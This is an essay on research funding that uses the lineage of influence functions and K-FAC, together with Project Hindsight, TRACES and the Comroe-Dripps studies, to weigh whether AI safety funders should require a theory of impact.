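The story is less surprising because robust statistics and neural network optimization share a calculation. A natural-gradient step multiplies the average gradient over the training data by an inverse curvature matrix, and an influence estimate does the same with the gradient on one example. A program that computes natural-gradient steps therefore needs little change to compute influence estimates.

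Koh and Liang describe computing with the inverse Hessian as a problem already well studied in second-order optimization. They took their solvers from that literature and cite Martens's 2010 paper on Hessian-free optimization. For the statistics, they credit Cook and others but do not cite Hampel. Cook wanted to find the observations that most affect a regression, and Koh and Liang wanted to do much the same for an image classifier. The people who connected 1970s statistics to machine learning therefore had similar purposes and differed mostly in the size of their models.

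The two lines of research also had a researcher in common, Roger Grosse, who co-wrote the K-FAC paper and led the 2023 study. In the 2023 talk, Grosse said that the study relied heavily on Juhan Bae's doctoral research and that Nelson Elhage had built its core infrastructure. K-FAC had been public for two years when Koh and Liang chose slower solvers, and for eight when one of its inventors applied it to a language model with 52 billion parameters. Publishing the tool was evidently not enough for it to be used this way quickly. The history therefore supports recruiting optimization experts to work on safety at least as well as it supports funding optimization research that has no safety rationale.

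### What would have happened without K-FAC

An approximation like K-FAC was probably necessary for the 2023 study. Grosse said that iterative methods had only been scaled to models with hundreds of millions of parameters, and that the interesting patterns of generalization appear only in much larger models. If the study had stopped at its smallest model, it would have reported mainly that influential passages share words with the query.

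Most other curvature approximations of the time would not have worked either. Martens and Grosse compare K-FAC with TONGA, a 2008 method that gives each unit of a layer its own curvature matrix. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means 1,000 matrices with a million entries each, or 1,000 numbers per weight, whereas K-FAC needs about two. TONGA compresses its matrices, which adds further error.

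Heskes had already factored the curvature in 2000 the way Martens and Grosse later did in K-FAC. Daniel Povey and two colleagues developed another training method with a similar factorization at the same time as K-FAC. Their method used the empirical Fisher, which Martens and Grosse had found less effective, and it had simpler damping and no momentum.

Most of what made K-FAC a better optimizer than these two is irrelevant to influence. Its adaptive damping, update rescaling and special momentum all serve training, and the 2023 computation uses none of them. The one addition that matters is estimating the output-gradient matrix S from sampled labels. Heskes computed S exactly, which would be very slow for a language model because it has one output for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands. Without Martens and Grosse, anyone applying Heskes's method to a language model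 would have had to find this shortcut, but it is not an obscure one.

Neither of these papers was essential, though the idea they share may have been, because either paper could have supplied it without the other. Similarly, removing one of two near-duplicate training examples may change a model little because the other remains.

Researchers have since traced the behaviour of large language models without Kronecker factors, as Chang and colleagues did with TrackStar on a model with 8 billion parameters. K-FAC was therefore not the only way to reach these studies, but it probably brought them forward by a year or two. Without it, the delay could have been longer, because the developers of later methods already knew from the 2023 study that such a search was worth the computation. On the other hand, Berglund and colleagues found the reversal curse without influence functions.

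A grant's value to a safety funder also depends on whether the research would have happened without it. Faster training saves companies a great deal of money, so K-FAC could attract support from Google whether or not it helped safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an optimization project has a 2% chance of producing a tool worth 100 units to safety, and a 90% chance of finding money elsewhere. The grant then adds 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 units on average. A project aimed at safety, with a 5% chance of an equally good tool and only a 20% chance of other support, adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 units, twenty times as much. It is easy to forget the chance of other support, which was probably high for K-FAC.

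The argument also includes only the benefits. The same line of research includes Shampoo, SOAP and Muon, and developers now use Muon to train some of the largest models. Anyone who thinks faster AI progress leaves too little time for safety research would have to weigh these optimizers against the influence studies. A safety funder in 2015 might have declined to fund K-FAC because it would speed up AI development, and that would not obviously have been a mistake.

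### One success out of how many

K-FAC comes up in this discussion because it turned out to be useful. Hundreds of other optimization papers from the same years also had no safety rationale, but nobody discusses them in this context because safety researchers never needed them. We can tell from an example chosen in hindsight that research without a safety aim is sometimes useful for safety, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

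Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers write 10,000 papers without a safety rationale, of which 20 later help with safety, and 100 papers with one, of which 10 help. Tracing the 30 useful papers would correctly show that two thirds had no safety rationale. But a paper with a rationale was 50 times as likely to be useful (10% against 0.2%). A funder who can pay for 100 papers per round should expect ten useful ones each round by requiring a rationale, but only about one every five rounds by picking at random from papers without one.

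Part of the original argument still holds despite this example. If safety researchers ignored all work without a safety rationale, they would lose two thirds of their useful tools. That is a good reason for them to read widely, but a weaker reason to fund such work.

### Studies that traced innovations backwards

American science agencies argued over the same question in the 1960s. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes a study of whether the Department of Defense's spending on research had paid off. Teams of engineers and scientists studied 20 weapons and other military systems, compared most of them with their predecessors, and looked for the new knowledge that explained the improvement. They traced that knowledge to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the first work to test it.

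Two leaders of the project, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, reported in *Science* in 1967 that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events, came from undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge without a particular need in mind.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected research, sponsored a study that reached the opposite conclusion. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for studying unstable molecules). About 70% of the events behind these five innovations were research without a practical mission.

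In 1976 the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a third study in *Science*, on the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease. They picked out 529 key articles and judged that 41% reported work that had no clinical aim at the time.

| Study | What it traced | How far back | Share without a practical aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | 1945 | 0.3% |
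| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | The 1850s | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | No fixed limit | 41% |

Part of the gap comes from the starting date. Hindsight counted only contributions made after the Second World War, so a team studying a system from 1960 could look back only 15 years. Some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine years for basic research on an assigned problem, and the team would miss most of the research that took that long. In TRACES, research without a mission peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Its history of ferrites runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to computers in the early 1950s.

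The choice of cases also affects the results. An improved missile draws mainly on recent engineering, because its predecessor already contains the older science. Something new, such as the first electron microscope, has no predecessor, so the older science is counted as contributing to it. The studies also used different definitions, and someone had to judge whether each piece of work had a practical aim. When Jonathan Grant and two colleagues re-examined Comroe and Dripps's study in 2003, they concluded that its method was not reliable enough to repeat.

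Each agency's study also supported its own budget. In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis. The criticism of TRACES is fair, since five hand-picked innovations can't represent technology in general. But the Department of Defense also used its report's findings to justify asking for more research money. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in 1966 that an early draft of the department's report called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small", and that this passage was rewritten after government science offices raised concerns.

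The starting date has the same effect in the history of influence functions. Tracing the 2023 study back ten years gives four main works: K-FAC, Koh and Liang's paper, EK-FAC and the PBRF. One of the four is known to have had safety funding. Going back to 1968 adds six more, by Hampel, Jaeckel, Cook, Pearlmutter, Amari and Heskes, and the share falls to one in ten. Safety funding looks less important in the longer trace only because that trace covers decades in which there was hardly any.

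All three studies started from successes, so none can show how often either kind of research succeeds. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged this limit and warned readers not to take its findings as a rejection of fundamental science. It remarked that people who knew no wave mechanics and only wanted a smaller amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor. The Office had also hoped to calculate the return on research spending, but it found no simple way to divide up the credit, because over 80% of the events had been used in more than one weapon system and each system combined many advances that were worth little separately.

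The Hindsight teams traced knowledge backwards because its contributors had seldom known about many of its eventual applications, which supports the argument that research can have unforeseen uses. They also concluded that having a specific application in mind was not enough to predict whether applied research would be used. It seemed to matter more whether the scientist knew what engineers needed and whether the engineers knew who was working on it. New knowledge mostly travelled through personal contact. K-FAC reached language models through one of its inventors, which fits this pattern well.

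### Whether safety research should need a theory of impact

Alignment researchers disagree about whether to insist that a project have a theory of impact, which is an account of how it would reduce risk. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued for more explicit accounts in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They listed questions for researchers about how a project would lower the chance of a catastrophe and whether it would also make AI more capable in general. K-FAC shows why the second question is useful, since its direct purpose was to make training faster.

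The best reply is that people are bad at answering such questions. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists about twenty ways in which understanding a network's internals might help. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published a year later, disputes most of them. If informed people can disagree this much about a whole field, a paragraph in a grant application may mainly measure how well the applicant writes. A panel's judgement can also be wrong. In several cases that the Hindsight teams examined, a scientist who made an important contribution had broken with colleagues over the right approach and had to find new funding. The report recommends that every field have more than one source of funding.

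Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) proposes defining the field by what it studies rather than by its predicted consequences, partly because the effects of fundamental research are so hard to foresee. The field's subjects would be the worst ways AI systems might misbehave and the scientific understanding of how they think. The 2023 influence study clearly fits this definition, whatever anyone expected it to achieve. K-FAC doesn't, so even this fairly permissive rule would have left it to other funders.

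The best reply to Ngo's side is that research without a safety aim can take too long to become useful. Hampel's thesis was applied to a large language model after 55 years, and K-FAC after eight. Someone who expects dangerous AI within five years can't wait that long and should prefer research whose use is already visible, while someone who expects it in thirty years has time for more exploration. The disagreement about theories of impact is therefore partly about how soon the danger will come.

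In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a middle position. They want researchers to choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and to check progress on measurable tasks. They still allow open-ended exploration if it has a time limit, takes place in a setting likely to be useful, and ends with a practical test. The 2023 study would probably have met this standard, because the team could quickly check whether the scores matched the PBRF on small models.

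This suggests that a safety funder should ask for more than curiosity, but less than a full account of how a project will prevent a catastrophe. The funder could ask which open problem a tool might help with, who would try it, and whether anyone else would pay for it. Koh and Liang could have answered all three questions easily in 2017. Martens and Grosse could have answered only the last one in 2015, but because Google would have paid for their work, a safety funder's refusal would probably not have set safety research back.
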